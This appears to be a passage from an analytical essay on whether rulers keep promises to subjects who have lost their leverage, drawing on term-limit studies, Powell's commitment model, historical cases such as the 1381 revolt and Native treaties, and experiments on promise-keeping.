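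When Besley and Case extended their data to the mid-1990s, the effect on taxes and spending had faded. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, attribute this to a change in who the lame ducks were. In the 1950s, most were serving the only term they were allowed. Many states later permitted two terms, so more and more lame ducks had already won re-election. These governors had more experience, and voters had already had a chance to remove the worst performers.

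Alt and colleagues separated the two influences using data from 1950 to 2000 on states that changed their limit from one term to two. They isolated the threat of removal by comparing first-term governors who could run again with those who could not, since neither group had won re-election. To isolate competence, they compared second-term lame ducks with first-term lame ducks, since neither group could run again.

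| Difference from first-term lame ducks | First-term governors who could run again | Second-term lame ducks |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | About 5% lower | About 4% lower |
| Taxes per person | About 4% lower | About 3% lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.7 points higher | 0.5 points higher (not statistically significant) |

The threat of removal and the selection of better governors therefore had effects of about the same size. Once most lame ducks were in their second term, each effect made the other almost undetectable. In the game between ruler and subjects, only the effect of the threat of removal measures the subjects' leverage. Selection resembles their search for an honest ruler, and it does not help people who never had a chance to choose.

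These figures are only a rough measure of broken promises. Alt and colleagues treat higher taxes and spending as a sign that a governor is working less hard for voters, partly because earlier research found that voters punish governors for rapid growth in both. But some of the extra money may have paid for services people wanted, which makes these figures harder to interpret than theft.

In Brazil, mayors can serve no more than two terms in a row. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the reports on 476 municipalities to add up the money involved in rigged contracts, diverted funds and inflated invoices. It came to 5.5 percent of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4 percent under second-term mayors. After accounting for other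 differences between the mayors and their municipalities, Ferraz and Finan estimate that mayors who could run again stole 27 percent less. In an average municipality, a second-term mayor took about $55,000 more.

A lottery selected the municipalities for audit, but whether a mayor was in a second term was not random. Second-term mayors had all won re-election, and politicians who are good at winning elections may also be good at stealing. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win a second term, and the gap remained. It also remained when they compared mayors who had barely won re-election with newcomers who had barely beaten an incumbent. They could not entirely rule out that mayors learn to steal with practice, but the gap persisted among mayors with equal political experience.

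This is some of the best evidence that officials behave worse when voters can no longer remove them. Mayors who hoped for re-election stole less, but many of them still stole, and auditors found at least one case of corruption in 79 percent of the municipalities.

### Legislators who are leaving

Studies of the United States Congress have found weaker effects. In *Time Series Evidence on Shirking in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Lott and Bronars (1993) followed members' votes from 1975 to 1990. Members voted much the same way throughout their careers, and the changes in their last term were too small to matter economically. Alt and colleagues report that the same study found that retiring members voted less often, and that several other studies found that members followed their own views more closely in their final term.

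Members may vote the same way in their last term as before because voters chose people who already agreed with them. The threat of losing office would then have had little effect on their earlier votes, so stable voting need not mean that they were keeping promises they would have liked to break.

Members who retire have also chosen to leave, often from safe seats. Schönenberger (2024), in *Out of Office, Out of Step?*, avoids this problem by studying the sessions Congress holds after an election but before the new members take their seats, when members who have just lost vote on the same bills as colleagues who have just won. He compares narrow losers with narrow winners from the same party, so that chance largely decided who was leaving. The losers moved towards more extreme positions, Democrats to the left and Republicans to the right, and the change was larger among members whose seats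 had been less safe.

Schönenberger's method is the stronger test of what happens when the threat of removal disappears, but it applies to members who had been under unusual pressure. Lott and Bronars's result may still describe the ordinary retiring member fairly well. Together, the two results suggest that a last period changes behaviour most when someone has been acting against his own wishes to please the people who could punish him. A ruler who would rather keep 30 than pay it is in that position every period.

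### What still restrains an official who is leaving

A last term in office is rarely a true last period, because officials go back to living among the people they governed, under laws that somebody else now enforces. Lott (1990), in *Attendance Rates, Political Shirking, and the Effect of Post-Elective Office Employment*, found that departing members of Congress did not neglect their duties if both they and their children went on to work in government or lobbying, but that some neglect remained in other cases. Carey (1994), in *Political shirking and the last term problem*, compares the hold that parties keep over departing members to a pension system. The dissertation *Horizon problems in Congress?* adds that residents resent members who take advantage of their last term and that prospective employers punish them for it.

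In the running example, suppose 20 of the 60 in leverage over an official comes from the threat of losing the next election, and the other 40 from the courts, his party and his later career. When he can no longer run, the largest promise he will keep falls from 54 to 36, so he still pays 30. A study of his last term would find no change, but that would not show that he would still pay if he also controlled the courts and the party and never had to look for another job.

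The small effects found among governors and legislators are therefore equally compatible with rulers breaking all their promises once their subjects have no leverage over them and with rulers keeping their word out of decency. Distinguishing the two would require observing officials who had no reason at all to fear the people they governed. Term limits do not produce such officials, because they remove the next election but leave other reasons for fear.

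The Brazilian evidence comes closest, because other restraints varied from place to place. Where there were local media or a public prosecutor, Ferraz and Finan found little difference between first-term and second-term mayors. In municipalities without local media, about 80 of the 476, the possibility of re-election reduced the share of audited money involved in corruption by 9 percentage points. Elections seem to have mattered more there because mayors faced fewer other restraints, even though voters would have found it harder to learn what their mayor had stolen. Legal punishment also has some lasting effect. *Do government audits reduce corruption?*, a later study of the same programme, found that corruption was about 8 percent lower in municipalities that auditors had visited before. Even the least supervised of these mayors governed under a federal state that could audit and prosecute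 them. Few could expect to return to office, and only 12 percent of the second-term mayors won the post again in 2008.

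## Promises that fall due after the subjects have lost their power

A promise that a ruler makes while his subjects are strong may fall due after they have become weak. Suppose they agree to work for ten years in return for a pension of 30 a year from year eleven, by which time machines will do their work. In year one the ruler would lose 60 a year if they stopped working, so he has good reason to make the promise, but by year eleven he loses nothing by breaking it. Only the leverage the subjects still have after a payment falls due protects that payment, however much they had when he made the promise.

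The subjects can't use their early strength to punish a default that hasn't happened yet. In year five, while they are still strong, they could refuse to work unless the ruler put money beyond his own reach, but that would amount to paying them in year five. Subjects who expect to become weak therefore do better to ask for payment while they are strong. Whether the ruler can afford this depends on how quickly the subjects are losing power.

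### Paying before the power is gone

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyzes when such bargains break down. He focuses mainly on wars between states, but the same reasoning covers coups, civil wars and revolutions. In his model, two sides divide an income each period, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Either side can use force to try to win the whole income, but doing so destroys part of it. Each side's chance of winning changes over time.

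Suppose the subjects' leverage is their ability to revolt. The ruler's income is 100 per period, worth 1,000 today at δ = 0.9. A revolt would destroy a fifth of it for good, and the winner would keep the rest, worth 800. If the subjects have an even chance of winning (p = 0.5), a revolt is worth 400 to them and 400 to the ruler. Both would prefer that the ruler reliably pay the subjects 50 per period, which would give each side 500.

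In each period of this game, the ruler makes a payment, and the subjects then either stay quiet or revolt. In the earlier game the ruler paid last, so the whole arrangement failed if the final round was known. Here the subjects can still respond after he pays, and only the payments due after they lose their power are not backed by the threat of revolt.

Assume for now that the ruler never pays more than he must to prevent a revolt. If p stays at 0.5, a revolt next period will still be worth 400 to his subjects, or 360 today, so a payment of 40 is enough to make them wait. If p is about to fall, they lose more by waiting, so he has to pay them more.

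| Subjects' chance of winning next period | Value today of waiting to revolt then | Payment that keeps the peace now | Can he pay it out of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 360 | 40 | Yes |
| 0.45 | 324 | 76 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 288 | 112 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 400 | No |

If p keeps falling by 0.05 per period, the ruler pays 76 now, 72 in the next period and so on down to 40 in the tenth, then nothing. Together these payments are worth 400 today, the same as a revolt at the start, so he has paid the subjects in full by the time they are powerless.

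If p falls by 0.1, the ruler is 12 short of what he must pay now to prevent a revolt. He would promise to pay the 12 later, but next period a revolt will be worth only 320 to the subjects, and he will pay only enough to prevent that weaker revolt. They therefore revolt now. If their power is about to vanish, he would need four periods' income at once. He can prevent a revolt only if p falls by no more than about 0.083 per period. He can therefore buy peace if the subjects lose their power evenly over six periods, but not if they lose it over five.

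Powell's own condition is more forgiving, because it allows the subjects to receive more than a revolt is worth. Peace saves the 200 that a revolt would destroy, and as in the folk theorem, the division of this saving depends on what each side expects of the other. Let B be the value of all the income, and let R and S be what the ruler and the subjects can each secure by fighting now. If R′ is what the ruler will be able to secure next period, peace is certain to fail when

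δR′ − R > B − (R + S).

The left side measures how fast power is shifting towards the ruler, and the right side is the saving from peace, here 200. If p is about to drop from 0.5 to 0.4, the left side is 0.9 × 480 − 400 = 32, so a peaceful deal is still possible if the subjects can count on a share of the saving. If p is about to drop to zero, the left side is 0.9 × 800 − 400 = 320, and no deal can hold. The same is true whenever p is about to drop from 0.5 to below one in six.

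Patience makes the problem worse because it raises the value of winning a revolt, while the ruler still has only one period's income to pay with. If δ is 0.99 and he pays no more than he must, he can't prevent a revolt once p falls by even one percentage point per period.

If the ruler had savings of 300 in gold as well as his income of 100, he could pay 400 at once. He could also hand over land or mines, but only if he couldn't take them back later. Payment in advance, which some proposals for sharing AI wealth also use, therefore requires the ruler to have enough wealth now and some way to prevent himself from taking it back.

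### Minorities in a new state

Fearon (1998) applied this reasoning to ethnic minorities in newly independent countries. A new government often has a weak army and police force, so a minority may have a fair chance of breaking away in the first few months but a much smaller one once the government has built up its forces. The majority would rather guarantee the minority's rights than fight a war, but nobody will be able to hold it to those guarantees later. The minority may therefore fight at once, even though both sides would prefer a settlement they could rely on. One of Fearon's examples was the Serb minority in Croatia, which took up arms as Croatia became independent in 1991.

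Most minorities don't revolt. Fearon and Laitin (1996) stress in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* that peaceful relations between ethnic groups are far more common than large-scale violence. The numerical example suggests one reason. If a minority has only a one-in-ten chance of winning, a revolt is worth 80 to it, and the government can pay that out of a single period's income even if the minority is about to lose all its power. Only groups with a better than one-in-eight chance are too expensive to pay off in a single period. The danger is greatest for groups that are strong now but will soon be weak, and few minorities are in that position.

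Wars may also start because each side misjudges the other's strength. Powell accepts that such misjudgments explain a good deal, but doubts that they can explain long wars. He cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of fighting, each side usually has an accurate idea of the other's capabilities. Yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years.

### Handing over power instead of money

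A ruler who can't pay enough in advance may be able to give his subjects control over later payments. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) use this idea in *A Theory of Political Transitions* to explain why elites have sometimes given the vote to people who would use it to tax them. Citizens without the vote can threaten revolution, but usually only for a short time, such as during a recession. The elite can respond by repressing them, making concessions such as redistributing income, or giving up power.

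The elite loses less by making concessions than by granting democracy, and it stays in charge of policy. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that citizens may therefore reject concessions, since the elite can cancel them when the danger has passed. They compare the elite to a customer who takes goods today and promises to pay tomorrow. The trader is safer with a postdated cheque, because he then decides whether to cash it. Democracy similarly lets the people who will receive transfers decide on them.

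Suppose the subjects' chance of winning is about to drop from 0.5 to zero. The ruler can't pay them 400 now, so he gives them the vote, and they tax him 50 per period. This would be worth 500 to them if it lasted forever. But he may stage a coup once they can no longer revolt. If the chance of a coup that ends the payments for good is q per period, the vote is worth

50/(1 − 0.9(1 − q)).

This is at least 400 only if q is below about 3 percent. Subjects who expect a coup within twenty or thirty periods would do better to revolt now.

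Acemoglu and Robinson argue that democracy is harder to reverse than a policy because it comes with a set of institutions and involves more people in politics. In their theory, redistribution still gives the elite a motive for a coup, and very unequal societies may go back and forth between democracy and dictatorship.

Acemoglu (2025), in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, distinguishes two kinds of power that affect what governments do. One is the power that political institutions confer, such as the vote, and the other is the power that groups have in practice because they are rich, well organised or able to threaten violence. A ruler who gives his subjects the vote but keeps an army that would obey him in a coup has made another promise that he could break. Once his subjects can no longer revolt, the vote protects them only if he still needs people, such as soldiers or officials,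 who would refuse to help him take it away.

The same problem can worry a group that is about to gain power. Before South Africa's 1994 election, leaders of the African National Congress feared that the party would win more than two-thirds of the vote, which would have allowed it to rewrite the constitution alone. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, they tried to avoid this, presumably to reassure the white minority, which was losing political control but could still disrupt the new order or move its capital abroad.

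It is hard to estimate how long a threat of revolution lasts. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, assumes that people revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards, and that they gradually get used to being poorer. Ova uses research on how quickly happiness recovers after a setback to calculate that the opportunity to revolt lasts roughly four to nine years. If the subjects' power declined evenly over that time, the ruler in the example could pay for peace in the longer cases but not in the shortest. But a threat can also end in other ways, and when rebels have gathered in one place, it may end as soon as they go home.

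### The charters of 1381

In May 1381, villagers in Essex drove out a tax collector enquiring about an unpaid poll tax. By mid-June, rebels from Essex and Kent had entered London, burned palaces and destroyed legal records. On 14 June, Richard II, who was fourteen, met the Essex rebels at Mile End. They asked him to abolish villeinage, a form of serfdom, and to let them rent land at fourpence an acre. He agreed. The chronicler Froissart, cited in *‘Grace for the rebels’* (Lacey, 2007), wrote that the king ordered more than thirty clerks to write out charters and letters of protection.

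Many of the Essex rebels then went home. The next day King Richard met the Kentish rebels at Smithfield and agreed to their demands too. One of his men killed their leader, Wat Tyler, during the meeting, but Richard persuaded the crowd to leave with another promise. He soon revoked what he had granted, and the authorities executed the surviving leaders.

British History Online's *The Roll of the Parliament Held at Westminster* records the king's explanation to the parliament that met that November. His treasurer told the members that Richard had freed the villeins under constraint, when he lacked his rightful power as king, and had known that he could not lawfully do so. Richard had repealed the grants, he said, as soon as God restored his authority. The treasurer asked whether Parliament approved of the repeal, and added that the king would free the villeins if the members wished. Lords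 and Commons replied unanimously that they would never consent, even if it were their dying day.

By then the villeins could no longer punish the king, but the landowners could. The treasurer had just told them that the king was heavily in debt, and he would need their help to raise money. Like the captains at Myerson's court, they met in one place and could respond to a breach together. They also had a legal objection to his promise, since he had given away rights that belonged to them. The case is therefore an imperfect test of what a ruler does when his subjects lose their power, because even a king who wanted to keep his word to the villeins would have had to defy the landowners he depended on.

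Richard did authorise a general pardon for the rebels in December. The Commons had asked for one in the interests of peace, and had warned that worse trouble might follow unless the government dealt with the oppression that had caused the revolt. Landowners apparently feared another rising enough to accept a pardon, which did them little harm, but not enough to give up their villeins.

The rebels may have believed the king for several reasons. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that people in this position can't be sure whether a ruler will keep his word, and may think it better to gamble on his promise than to reject it. The chronicles that Lacey examines suggest that the rebels also hoped for more from the king than from his officials. They declared their loyalty to him throughout and blamed corrupt local officials for their troubles. They also attached great importance to documents. At St Albans,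 tenants forced the abbot to grant them charters, and according to the abbot they kept copies even after surrendering the originals. But the king had revoked his own charters, and anyone who wanted to enforce one had to rely on his courts.

Villeinage died out over roughly the next century anyway. The Black Death of the 1340s had killed so many people that labour remained scarce, and a villein who disliked his lord's terms could often find work elsewhere. This leverage lasted, unlike the occupation of London, and through it the villeins gradually gained much of what the king had promised them.

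Four centuries later, a similar thing happened in what is now Colombia, where a Spanish royal official had doubled the sales tax and tightened the state's tobacco monopoly. In 1781, between fifteen and twenty thousand rebels, who called themselves Comuneros, marched to within reach of Bogotá. The archbishop, who was then effectively in charge, accepted all thirty-five of their demands and persuaded them to go home. After more troops arrived from the coast, the government hanged four of the rebels, displayed their heads, hands and feet, and cancelled the agreement. It could not defend the cancellation by appealing to landowners' rights, because the revenue it had given up and was now taking back was its own.

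### Treaties with Native nations

In treaties with the United States, Native nations often gave up land immediately in exchange for later payments and protection. Much of what the government owed therefore fell due after its position had grown stronger.

In the 1780s, Native nations were still strong enough to make it dangerous for the United States to break its treaties with them. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts that George Washington feared a war with them and ordered General Josiah Harmar to remove Americans who had settled on land that treaties reserved to tribes. Harmar evicted some, but more kept coming. By 1786, the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Shawnee and several other nations had formed an alliance in response. The nations had enough power to make the government try to keep its promise, but not enough to stop the settlers, who were not parties to the treaties.

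The balance of power then moved steadily against the tribes. *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (Spirling 2012) analyses the wording of almost 600 treaty documents signed between the Revolutionary War and the early twentieth century. Spirling found that the terms became harsher as the United States gained economic and military strength. In 1871 Congress took away the president's power to negotiate treaties with tribes, but he found that this had little effect on the terms. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s* (Spirling 2014) emphasises the shift in power early in the nineteenth century.

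This is strong evidence that the weaker side's terms depended on its strength at the time, but it does not show how often the government kept to those terms. Some treaties explicitly let the government change its commitments. In 1861, the Arapaho and Cheyenne signed one that let the president, with Congress's consent, alter the terms of earlier treaties.

Congress promised in 1871 to honour the roughly 368 treaties the United States had ratified since 1778, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. Six years later it took the Black Hills, which an 1868 treaty had reserved for the Sioux, after prospectors found gold there. The Sioux had defeated the army at the Little Bighorn in 1876, but by 1877 most had surrendered and depended on government rations.

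### Rebels who disarm

A civil war settlement usually requires rebels to give up the army that got the government to negotiate. In *Committing to Peace*, Walter tries to explain why combatants so often return to war after signing a comprehensive peace agreement. She argues that the most dangerous time is when they have to carry it out, because neither side can enforce the terms or credibly commit to them. In the numerical example, rebels who disarm all at once reduce their chance of winning from 0.5 to zero, and the government can't pay them the 400 that would make disarming worthwhile.

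One possible solution is to disarm in stages. Powell discusses an earlier model of Fearon's in which two sides bargain over territory that also gives them military strength. If each concession changes their relative power only slightly, they can keep making concessions without fighting. Rebels could similarly surrender their weapons in ten batches, each lowering p by 0.05, and collect the payments, which fall from 76 to 40, as they go. This doesn't work if a single step changes relative power a lot. Powell's example is a mountain pass that gives whoever holds it a military advantage.

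Rebels could also keep their weapons, but that is expensive for both sides. If each side had to spend 10 per period to guard against the other, their combined spending would be worth 200, as much as a revolt would destroy. If they had to spend any more, at least one side would prefer to fight, however they divided what was left. Powell finds this reasoning in a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

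The remaining option is to bring in an outside power. If it would impose a loss of 60 per period on a government that broke the settlement, disarmed rebels would be as well protected as subjects with leverage of 60. Walter's article *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) found that 55 percent of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement between 1940 and 1990, compared with 20 percent of civil wars. It also found that negotiations to end a civil war always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed when none did.

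These results fit the theory, but they come from a small number of settlements. Outside powers choose where to intervene and may prefer wars in which both sides already want peace, which would make their guarantees look more effective than they are. A guarantor can also leave, and after that the government faces no penalty for breaking its promises. The rebels have given up their own leverage and now depend on the guarantor, which will act only while it thinks the peace is worth the money and troops.

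### Promises revived after a century

Some governments have returned to promises long after the people who received them lost the power to fight. In 1840, representatives of the British Crown and Māori chiefs in New Zealand signed the Treaty of Waitangi, whose English version guaranteed Māori possession of their lands. War, confiscation and purchase then deprived Māori of most of their land, and in 1877 a judge called the treaty "a simple nullity". In 1975, as Māori protesters marched the length of the North Island over the loss of their land, Parliament set up a tribunal to hear complaints about breaches of the treaty. In 1985, Parliament allowed the tribunal to consider claims going back to 1840. In the 1990s, the government agreed to settlements of NZ$170 million each with two large tribal groups, Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu, and apologised to both.

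Māori could not have resumed the wars of the 1860s, but they had gained leverage through voting, protests and lawsuits. In 1987, the New Zealand Māori Council won a ruling that prevented the government from transferring public land to state-owned companies until it had protected possible treaty claims. The government wanted those transfers as part of its economic reforms, so it had good reason to negotiate. The settlements still returned only a small part of what the tribes had lost.

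In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills. They have refused the money because they want the land. Forty years later, in *McGirt v. Oklahoma*, the Court ruled by five votes to four that Congress had never abolished the reservation that treaties had promised the Creek Nation in what is now Oklahoma. So only the federal government, not the state, had the right to try Jimcy McGirt, a Native man accused of serious crimes there.

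The Creek Nation had no army to enforce *McGirt*, but Oklahoma could not ignore the Supreme Court without a conflict with the federal government. The ruling placed little burden on Congress, since private owners kept their land. It also left Congress free to abolish the reservation, as long as it said so clearly. In 2022, the Court reduced the ruling's effect by allowing states to prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. *McGirt* is therefore good evidence that a court can hold one part of a government to a promise that another part made, but much weaker evidence that a government will keep a burdensome promise when nobody can make it do so.

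Written promises helped in both countries because later generations could use them in court. The people who had first relied on the promises gained nothing from this. At δ = 0.9, a payment of 100 that arrives a century late is worth less than 0.01 on the day it was due.

### The problem of choosing cases

We can't tell from these cases how often rulers break promises to people who have lost their power. Acemoglu and Robinson chose the revolts of 1381 and 1781 to illustrate broken promises, and historians are more likely to write about a king who hanged people he had pardoned than about one who kept paying a pension. The Waitangi settlements and *McGirt* are equally unrepresentative, since they are famous partly because such reversals are rare.

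In theory, subjects who expect a ruler to break his promise should refuse it and fight, so the least trustworthy promises may never appear in a list of agreements. The accepted promises would then be the ones subjects had most reason to trust, and counting them would make rulers look more reliable than they are. But if desperate or badly informed people accept promises that others would reject, the list will contain many that were never likely to last, which would bias the count in the other direction.

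A fair test would include every promise that rulers made to groups who later became weaker, whether or not the promise was kept. It would then compare payments that fell due before and after each group lost its leverage. Spirling's collection of treaties comes close to including every such promise, but he studied the treaties' terms rather than whether they were kept. Walter compared civil wars that ended in a settlement with those that did not, but when disarmed rebels kept what the government had promised them, an outside power was often there to insist on it.

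## Promises kept when nobody can punish

So far, the ruler has cared only about his income. Such a ruler keeps the transfer as soon as nobody can punish him, but many people dislike breaking their word or leaving others in need. Suppose that every period in which he fails to pay feels to him like losing M. He then pays as long as

T ≤ δL + M.

When leverage is zero, the ruler pays only if M is at least as large as T, so a mild dislike of cheating is not enough. In the example based on Pei's model, the proud ruler felt a payment of 30 as a loss of 12, so his M is 18. That is less than the 30 he would gain by cheating, so without leverage he would keep the money.

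### Promises to strangers

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested whether people keep promises they could safely break. In its game, player A can stay out, which gives both players $5, or trust player B. B can then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and give A a five-in-six chance of $12. The pair play only once, and if A gets nothing, he cannot tell which option B chose. If B cared only about money, he would take the $14, so A would stay out, just as the subjects withdraw in a single round of the ruler's game.

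The players were students in California, who earned about $16 for an hour. In some sessions B could first send A a written message. Across two versions of the game, 34 percent of Bs chose the generous option when nobody could send messages, and 57 percent did when B could. Messages from A to B made no significant difference. Among the Bs who could write, 79 percent of those who promised to be generous kept their promise, and 33 percent of those who made no promise were generous. Part of this gap probably arose because people who already meant to be generous were more willing to promise.

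*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment using a procedure that hid each person's choice from the experimenters. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, so the students were not just trying to impress the experimenters.

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is guilt aversion, meaning that people feel guilty when they give others less than those others expected. If B thinks A expects generous treatment with probability τ, B believes that taking the $14 will give A 10τ dollars less than A expected, on average. If γ is B's sensitivity to guilt, B is generous when 14 − 10γτ is less than 10. A promise raises A's expectations, and because B knows this, B would feel guiltier about taking the $14. As the theory predicts, generous Bs thought that A expected more of them.

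If this is right, a ruler is more likely to break his promise to subjects who have stopped expecting payment. A ruler with γ = 1.5 who breaks a promise to pay 30 feels guilt worth 45τ, where τ is the probability his subjects assign to being paid. He pays subjects who are 80 percent sure of him, because the guilt would be worth 36, which is more than the 30 he would save, but not subjects who are only 50 percent sure, because then it would be worth only 22.5.

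But generous people may assume that others can see they are generous, in which case their beliefs about A's expectations do not explain their behaviour. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of the promise from that of the expectation. He had 192 students in Germany exchange messages in pairs before a computer chose one of each pair to decide between the same payoffs, now in euros. Half of the deciders then got a new partner, whose earlier messages they could read. The partners did not know whether a switch had happened, so those who had received a promise expected about as much from a stranger as from the person who had made it.

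| Decider's situation | Chose the generous option |
|---|---|
| Had made a promise to this partner | 73% |
| Had made a promise to someone else; this partner had received one from another student | 54% |
| Had made a promise to someone else; this partner had received none | 52% |

Deciders realised that a new partner who had received a promise from someone else expected more than one who had not, yet they treated the two alike. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their own word, not just about other people's expectations. His baseline sessions, which had no partner switching, also reproduced the effect of communication, with the share of generous choices rising from 51 to 74 percent.

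A promise alone may not be enough, though. *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) reports a later experiment in which players could send only a bare promise or nothing. The players behaved much as if no messages had been possible. A ruler may likewise feel less bound by a standard official pledge than by a promise in his own words.

### When the recipient cannot retaliate

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If he rejects it, neither gets anything. The dictator game removes this veto, so the recipient must take whatever he is given. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, found significantly different results in the two games when they paid players real money, and concluded that fairness alone could not explain offers in the ultimatum game.

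*Social preferences across different populations* analyzes 96 ultimatum results and 144 dictator results. The average offer is 42.6 percent when recipients can veto it and 30.6 percent when they cannot. Removing the veto therefore cuts the average offer by more than a quarter but does not eliminate it. The drop is larger in richer countries. In the most developed country in the data, the estimated offer falls from 38 to 21 percent, while in the least developed one the difference is not statistically significant.

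Average giving also hides wide variation between players. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) report in *Dictator game giving* that in Forsythe's $10 dictator game, 20 percent of players gave away half and 21 percent gave nothing. They also describe an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues in which the experimenters could not tell who had given what, and about two-thirds of dictators gave nothing. Bolton and colleagues found no effect of anonymity in their own experiment and suspect that differences in the instructions explain the conflicting results. If so, a ruler's generosity may depend heavily on how he sees his position, such as whether he thinks he has earned the money.

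An earlier experiment by Bolton and Zwick comes closest to the case of a ruler whose subjects have lost their leverage. The first player chose between splitting $4 equally and taking a larger share. In one version, the second player could reject an unequal split and leave both with nothing. In the other, called the impunity game, rejecting it cost only the second player, much like a strike that no longer hurts the ruler. Over the last five rounds, the second player accepted an unequal split in 30 percent of games in the first version and in every impunity game. However, the first players could not give a small gift of their own choosing, which may have made them look more selfish than dictators in other experiments.

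In all these games, the money comes from the experimenter, whereas a ruler can also take what his subjects have earned. In *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game* (Bosman and van Winden, 2000), 78 people in Amsterdam, mostly students, first earned money in a half-hour computer task. Most earned 15 guilders, about $7.50. In each of the 39 pairs they then formed, one person chose what percentage of the other's earnings to take. The other could respond by destroying some or all of their own earnings before the transfer.

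Only three of the 39 takers took nothing. The average demand was 58.5 percent and the most common was 70 percent. Nobody who faced a demand below 70 percent destroyed anything, but eight of the 19 who faced a demand of 70 percent or more did, and seven of them destroyed all or nearly all of their earnings. The eight takers who demanded 75 percent or more asked for 84 percent on average, but because of this destruction they ended up with about 31 percent of their partners' earnings. Those who demanded between 60 and 67 percent got all they asked for. If responders had been unable to destroy anything, the takers who demanded the most would have done best.

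### Giving leaders more power

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues varied how much power a person had over others. They randomly chose 162 Swiss business students as leaders, gave each leader either one follower or three, and let the leaders decide everyone's pay. A leader could accept a default division, choose a more equal one, or take 50 extra points, which cost his followers 60. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points, which cost their followers 180. Leaders earned between about $12 and $21.

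| Leader's position | Estimated chance of a choice that enriched him and cost the group |
|---|---|
| One follower, without the 150-point option | 39% |
| Three followers, without the 150-point option | 61% |
| One follower, with the 150-point option | 59% |
| Three followers, with the 150-point option | 78% |

In a second experiment, the researchers first asked the students what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent approved of taking the extra money, and everyone was told this before play began. Leaders then made 15 decisions and earned $59 on average. Among leaders who had not approved of taking the extra money, 47 percent of those with little power never took it in the last ten decisions, compared with 19 percent of those whose power had increased. Leaders who scored higher on a personality test of honesty took less at first, but greater power still led them to take more.

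Random assignment makes this good evidence that the leaders' situation changed their behaviour. It is less clear that power itself was the cause. The 150-point option was also a bigger temptation, and a leader with three followers spread the same loss among them, so each lost 20 points instead of 60. Rulers also have both reasons to cheat, since they control large sums and can take a little from each of millions of people.

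### From students to rulers

In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, keeping a promise cost $4. *Social preferences across different populations* found that the amount at stake had no significant effect on offers, but the largest sum in its dictator games was about $110. Stakes this small can't show what a person would do with a country's income.

A ruler also has more to gain by cheating than a student in these experiments, and has advisers who can supply him with excuses. But he would do far more harm than a student who costs a stranger $12, and he might find that harder to live with. The experiments are better evidence that a motive to keep promises exists, and that its strength varies greatly from person to person, than of how strong it would be in any particular ruler.

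### The case for cheap generosity

A very rich ruler might need little of this motive. Until now, losing 30 has mattered equally to the ruler whatever his income, but most people would miss it less if they were richer. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which satisfaction equals the natural logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount, about 0.693. Paying 30 out of an income of 100 then lowers the ruler's satisfaction by ln(100/70) = 0.357.

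| Ruler's income | Cost of a fixed payment of 30 | Cost of a promised share of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.357 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.357 |

Suppose that breaking a promise would bother a ruler about a seventieth as much as doubling his income would please him. He would break a promise to pay his subjects a fixed 30 while he was poor but keep it once his income passed about 3,000, even if they could not punish him. If he had instead promised them a share of his income, he would pay at most about 1 percent, however rich he became. Slight goodwill can therefore protect people from destitution, but giving them a substantial part of a growing economy takes strong goodwill.

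Even a modest fixed payment may not reach everyone. Bolton and colleagues found that people who divided a gift among several recipients showed little tendency to treat them equally. A ruler with a little goodwill might favor his home region or people he finds sympathetic.

### Why a rich ruler might still not pay

The people who win power may have less goodwill than most. The experiments cannot show this, because the experimenters assigned the roles of dictator and leader at random. If one person in five has no goodwill, and such people are five times as likely as others to win a struggle for power, the chance that the winner has none is about 56 percent. Elections can have the opposite effect, as when American voters removed the worst governors before their second term. The objection is strongest against rulers who seize power or win it by outmanoeuvring rivals.

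A ruler with more money than he could ever spend on himself can also still value money because he has a rival. Suppose two rulers with incomes of 10,000 spend everything on weapons, and each one's chance of victory equals his share of the total spending. If one ruler pays 30 to his subjects, his chance falls from 50 to 49.9 percent, but if he pays them 30 percent of his income, it falls to 41 percent. This kind of rivalry therefore gives him much more reason to break a promise of a share than a promise of a fixed payment. But if the ruler who spent more always won, or if a ruler cared only about being the richest, paying even 30 could make him lose a close contest.

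Rivals may also bid up the price of land, energy and other things that subjects need. If those prices rose tenfold, the ruler would have to pay 300 to provide what 30 used to buy. At an income of 10,000, his loss would rise from 0.003 to 0.030, which is more than the goodwill of 0.01 in the example.

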